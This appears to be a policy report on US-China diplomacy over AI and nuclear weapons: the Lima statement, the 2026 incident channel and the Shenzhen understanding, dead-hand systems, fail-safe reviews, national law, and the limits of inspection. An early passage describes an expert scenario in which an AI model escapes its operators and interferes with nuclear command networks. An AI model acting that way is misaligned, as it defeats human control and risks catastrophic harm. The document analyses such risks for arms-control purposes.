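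According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the AI dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He was referring to AI models in general, many of them built by private companies. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

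Even so, an incident channel could reduce a nuclear danger that the Lima sentence does not address. A week before the summit, a group of American and Chinese security experts described that danger with a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, and Washington or Beijing has only minutes to decide whether the other government has attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the experts urged both governments to prepare for such events and that their work helps inform official discussions. The experts apparently belong to the long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

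In this scenario humans keep full control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a leader could still mistake the intrusion for the opening of a war, although no government ordered it. A promise that humans will make the decision does not prevent that mistake. A quick message that a model has escaped its operators and that the government is trying to stop it might help, if the other side believed it. An attacker would have every reason to send the same message, so the channel would work much better if each government had already explained how it tests and contains its models. The dialogue that Bessent described could supply some of that explanation.

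Trump said at the September summit that new guardrails were unattractive because the United States might lose its lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought modest steps were possible but substantial cooperation unlikely. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as valuable in their competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

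The channel is better evidence that rivals can talk about AI than that the 2024 Lima statement led them to do so. A different American administration negotiated the channel two years later, when fear of accidents with advanced models had become widespread. Neither side described the September agreement as a continuation of the Lima statement in its public account.

### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

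Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting that year's APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

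This subject is much wider than the one in Lima. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but the understanding covers them by implication, because launching them would be a major military action. It also covers conventional war, where the two countries have far more to gain from automation and where no earlier agreement between them had applied.

Bessent's version requires less of humans than the Lima statement, in which the presidents affirmed human *control* over a decision. In his version the machine makes the decision and humans need only be *involved*. An officer who watches an automated system, ready to switch it off, is involved, but is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". The scope is also uncertain. Bessent spoke first of "any" military decisions and then of "major" actions, and later in the interview said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human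 being involved". If only the launch of an operation counts, software could choose every target after that. The published wording comes from a television interview, which should not be analysed as if it were a treaty.

China's account does not confirm it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website on the day of the meeting, has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons, and it reports a proposal by Xi, not an agreement between the presidents. A fuller version of the report, Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), adds that Trump called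 for stronger cooperation on "super intelligence", in a list that also included farm products and energy.

The Chinese account does not contradict Bessent either. Xi may have said something about military AI that Beijing chose not to publish, or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as a specific agreement. The second possibility deserves some weight, because Xi had used nearly the same general phrase in Washington in September. Neither the Chinese summary nor the Reuters report quotes an agreed text, whereas both governments published the same sentence after Lima. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

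Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin did put their names to a text on nuclear weapons that day. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI. The three presidents command most of the world's nuclear weapons, and their governments had by then said separately that humans would keep control of them, so a sentence saying this would have been easy to add. Perhaps nobody thought it worth including, or somebody objected.

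The Lima statement addressed AI and nuclear weapons together, but in Shenzhen they were discussed separately, with AI treated as a general danger. The 2024 sentence therefore remains the most precise joint statement by China and the United States on AI and nuclear weapons. The sceptics were right that it obliged no one to continue the discussion, and when officials later began talking about AI, they started from other concerns. But Russia says it prefers closed discussions among nuclear powers, and the promised three-way dialogue on nuclear risks would include it in one. The Lima sentence is also short enough for Moscow to accept without revealing anything about its own systems. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

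## Proposals to go further, from declarations to binding rules

The best-developed proposals for stronger limits are older than the pledges. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre wrote them with various colleagues. They began by asking which governments would want to automate nuclear weapons.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expected the temptation to automate nuclear forces to be strongest for a government that doubts whether its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. Such a government may accept an unreliable machine because it fears having no deterrent at all. A regime afraid of a coup might also automate its forces so that it has to trust fewer officers. Horowitz and colleagues also thought that automation, used properly, could prevent accidents, transmit orders faithfully and give leaders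 more time.

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind in the 1980s, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) reports that senior Russian officials said in 2011 that Perimeter was combat ready and in 2018 that it had been improved.

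### Voluntary limits on launch and on uncrewed platforms

*AI and International Stability* (2021), which Horowitz and Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that nuclear-armed states agree, as a confidence-building measure, to keep humans in control of every launch decision. This would rule out any automatic trigger. The agreement could take the form of a treaty, parallel national statements, or something in between. States could hardly check whether their rivals complied, but Horowitz and Scharre argue that cheating would do little harm, since most states would presumably join only if the rule already matched their practice. A state that wants human control for its own reasons can follow the rule whatever others do.

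This is a fair defence of a voluntary pledge, but it also implies that the states most likely to join are those that least want to automate. The wording of a rule matters too, because a person in the Perimeter bunker still makes the launch decision, so a rule that requires only a human decision arguably permits the system. To exclude such a system, the rule would have to forbid any machine to hand over launch authority because it has concluded that an attack has happened. Depp and Scharre thought American policy already appeared to prohibit dead-hand systems, but they wanted the government to reject them explicitly, including any standing launch order that relies on an algorithm.

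The other measure would ban nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed bombers, submarines and other vehicles that can return to base. Missiles and torpedoes, which also have no crew, would remain legal. Depp and Scharre explain that firing a missile is a decision to carry out a nuclear strike, but sending an armed drone on patrol is not. Until someone makes that decision, control of the weapon depends on a radio link and the drone's software. American forces have lost drones in this way. In 2011 a stealth drone ended up in Iranian hands after its operators lost contact with it over Afghanistan, and in 2017 a small army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver.

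As far as Horowitz and Scharre knew in 2021, no state had deployed such a platform, so the ban would not have required anyone to give up an existing weapon. Russia was the most likely to object because it was developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that it could in principle send on patrol.

Outsiders could check compliance with this ban more easily than with most of the other proposals, because a bomber without a cockpit is easy to recognise in a photograph. Checking would be harder with the new American B-21 bomber, which carries a crew but is due to be able to fly without one. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard for nuclear missions. Depp and Scharre asked the Pentagon to make this official policy, because a general's preference does not bind his successors.

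Scharre and Depp returned to the subject two years later in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They saw "modest progress" towards agreement on human control and considered the Biden–Xi statement a valuable first step. They also judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. If so, governments still have time to write rules before the systems exist. But intelligence analysis is also the most likely way for AI to influence a nuclear decision indirectly, and none of these limits on launch or platforms would cover it.

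### Fail-safe reviews and a checklist

In a fail-safe review, a state examines how its own nuclear systems could fail or be misused, and how to prevent it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, has promoted such reviews since 2020 with partners in Europe and Asia. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* stresses that they need no negotiation, because each state can conduct its own. Its examples of fail-safe measures include coded locks on weapons and the rule that no single person can launch or detonate one. Congress ordered a new American review in 2022, and the reviewers finished it and briefed Congress in 2024. NTI has also held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

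In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called for a new generation of fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (NTI, 2026) warns that these assumptions may no longer hold. It also says that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review could bring the two groups together, and would cover the warning and advice stages, where a pledge about the launch order has no effect.

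A review does not by itself prohibit anything, and it binds only the government that orders it. Outsiders can learn that a review took place, but usually not what it found. The European Leadership Network (2026), one of NTI's partners, suggested that the five nuclear-weapon states support fail-safe measures in a joint statement connected to that year's NPT Review Conference. Such a statement would at least let other governments ask whether each of the five had held a review.

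*A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024), also from the European Leadership Network, pairs each recommendation with questions for a government to answer about itself, which a review could use. One recommendation is to use AI in NC3 only for tasks on which it has been thoroughly tested, and the matching question is which measures and benchmarks the government uses to judge success. Another is to check regularly for automation bias, and the matching question is whether the government has measurable signs that operators rely too much on the software. These questions are much more concrete than anything in the pledges, but the framework leaves governments to judge their own answers.

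### The Arms Control Association's programme

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, set out the most demanding programme in July 2026, in a speech to Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo in Italy. He wants all nine nuclear-armed states to commit themselves, "either through coordinated action or in a binding agreement", to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and to build barriers into their command systems that block escalation without human approval. According to the Arms Control Association, all but Israel and North Korea had by then affirmed human control in some form.

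Two of these barriers are fairly specific. AI used for early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, and AI software should not select nuclear targets, whether in advance planning or during a war. Physical separation would prevent a fault or an intruder in the warning software from setting off a launch directly. It would not prevent a repeat of the 1983 false alarm, because people would still relay warnings to those with launch authority. The rule on targets covers more of the decision, but its boundary is less certain. If an AI tool finds a mobile missile launcher in satellite images and a planner adds it to a target list, the planner has formally selected the target, although the software did most of the selecting.

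To make compliance visible, Kimball proposes that the nine nuclear-armed states regularly report the AI tools in their command systems, and the precautions they have taken, to a standing group of government experts. This builds on resolution 80/23, but a duty to report is unlikely to be adopted while none of these states supports even the resolution's voluntary version. The Arms Control Association returned to the subject in November with *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), which called for cooperative agreements to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

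Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This might protect human judgement better than the rules on AI would, because leaders would have time to check a warning.

### National law

A government that wants more than a declaration but cannot get a treaty can pass its own law. In April 2023, members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Depp and Scharre report that the bill would bar funding for any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". They also cite a precedent from the 1980s, when Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences.

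The provision that Congress did pass, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, is weaker. Under the text quoted by the Arms Control Association, American policy is that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This is narrower than the 2022 wording because it covers execution but not the information that reaches the president. Although it is in a statute, it only states policy. A ban on funding would have more force, because officials would need to show Congress that the money had not gone to a forbidden system.

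For Depp and Scharre, the main benefit of legislation is that a president cannot repeal a statute alone but can rewrite a Nuclear Posture Review. Congressional committees can also question officials in closed session, which no foreign inspector can do. However, the law binds only the United States, and although Beijing and Moscow can read it, they have to trust Congress to enforce it.

### What the pledge might cost in a crisis

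Governments seem to have given up little by making the pledges so far, because none admits to wanting a machine that launches nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such a machine might be useful for making threats. A nuclear threat against an enemy that can retaliate is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. Theorists compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can win if the other driver sees it. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way.

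The experiments used a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Some respondents read that Putin would decide whether to launch. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO attack.

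In the first study, of 800 British adults in September 2023, respondents rated the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, when the threat was automated. The share strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. A second study, of about 1,060 adults in February 2024, dropped the blunt statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy it.

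The third sample was 117 members of the British Parliament, who each read both versions in October 2024. They were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Yet they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, and they did not think an accident significantly more likely under automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a machine was involved, the members may have felt less sure of their estimates or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

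The evidence for a coercive advantage is therefore real but uneven. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article for a wider audience, summarises it more simply, reporting that automation made the threats more credible and respondents readier to back down. But the members of Parliament did not find the threats more credible, and the second public sample was not clearly readier to back down. All respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, the target might suspect a bluff. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre used the claim to have built an unstoppable dead hand as an example of a declaration nobody would believe.

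Even a modest advantage would mean that states give something up by keeping the pledge, which they have not had to do so far. A leader who is losing a confrontation could withdraw a declaratory commitment in one speech, and the withdrawal would make the threat more frightening. But nobody can build a reliable automatic launch system during a crisis. The decision that matters is whether to develop one, which a defence ministry makes years earlier. A ban on building or funding the system would apply to that decision, while a promise about who will decide on nuclear use might not.

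### What an inspector could learn

Suppose the United States and China agree that an officer must review every missile alarm before it reaches the leader, and that no warning computer may connect to the launch network. A Chinese inspector then visits an American warning centre to examine the program that separates real missile tracks from false ones.

The inspector could watch the officers at work, read their written procedures and follow the cables out of the computer room. The hosts could feed the program invented data and show that an alarm goes no further than an officer's screen until the officer passes it on. They could also let the inspector record a digital fingerprint of the program, a short code calculated from its files that changes whenever the files do, and check on the next visit that it still matches.

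None of this would prove that the hosts use the same program when the inspector is away, or that they have no other program at an undeclared site. Every routine update would change the fingerprint. The demonstration would show how the software handles the test data, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar object in a crisis, and with a machine-learning model even the full code might not show that. An automatic mode that operators switch on only in wartime could escape notice.

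It would be hardest to find out whether the officers exercise any judgement. Records of how often they overrule the software would help, but would also reveal how often the sensors raise false alarms and what the sensors tend to miss. An attacker could use this information, so the Americans would have good reason to refuse to share the records. Even the Americans could not be certain how much judgement the officers would exercise, since Shanahan points out that no current model or simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

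The think tank CNAS notes that outsiders cannot see an autonomous system's code but can often see what the system does, so it was more hopeful about rules for military drones at sea, where other navies can watch how a drone behaves. A warning system's most important behaviour would occur during a real alarm, when it would be too late to complain of a violation. Inspectors could therefore check a rule about cables or cockpits, at least at declared sites, much better than a rule about how carefully people review the software's output.

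### Binding or declaratory

Kimball argues that national policies and executive orders are inadequate because governments can change them. Treaties end too, as Kimball acknowledges. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in early 2026. But a government can let a policy lapse by omitting a sentence from its next report, while leaving a treaty or repealing a law usually takes a formal step that others can see and contest.

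Binding rules might also be more precise, since negotiators would have to decide which actions count as "critical", but governments could gain much of this precision without a treaty. Depp and Scharre want the Pentagon to decide, for example, whether an officer may bring the president an algorithm's recommendation without examining the data behind it. They also ask whether software that detects a missile being fuelled should report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". The second label is a conclusion and might alarm an analyst more. Such details belong in guidance that can change with the technology. CNAS notes that governments tried a century ago to apply older rules of naval warfare to submarines. A submarine could not follow them without surfacing and exposing itself to attack, and the rules collapsed in wartime.

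Secrecy is the strongest objection to a binding rule on warning software, since the information needed to prove compliance would also help an enemy. It is a much weaker objection to a rule on launch authority, which a state could accept without describing its sensors. The complaint about undefined terms is also much weaker against a launch authority rule, unless the drafters choose a vague phrase. The American bill of 2023 relies on the phrase "meaningful human control". In December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association, Russia opposed using that phrase in international agreements because it has no clear definition in international law.

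Negotiation would be slow in either case. Su and colleagues report that Washington dropped the nuclear provision from its non-binding 2023 declaration after consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". A treaty among nine rival nuclear powers would take far longer, but governments can legislate and conduct reviews in the meantime.

Critics also fear that binding rules would sacrifice safety benefits. The Federation of American Scientists says better detection could strengthen deterrence if governments manage the hazards. A broad ban on AI in nuclear command would give up that benefit. A ban limited to the launch decision would preserve it but rule out automatic retaliation, which could also be stabilising. CNAS acknowledges that leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. Depp and Scharre reply that the United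 States should instead make its retaliatory forces harder to destroy. That is good advice for a country that can afford more submarines, but poorer states may not have that option.
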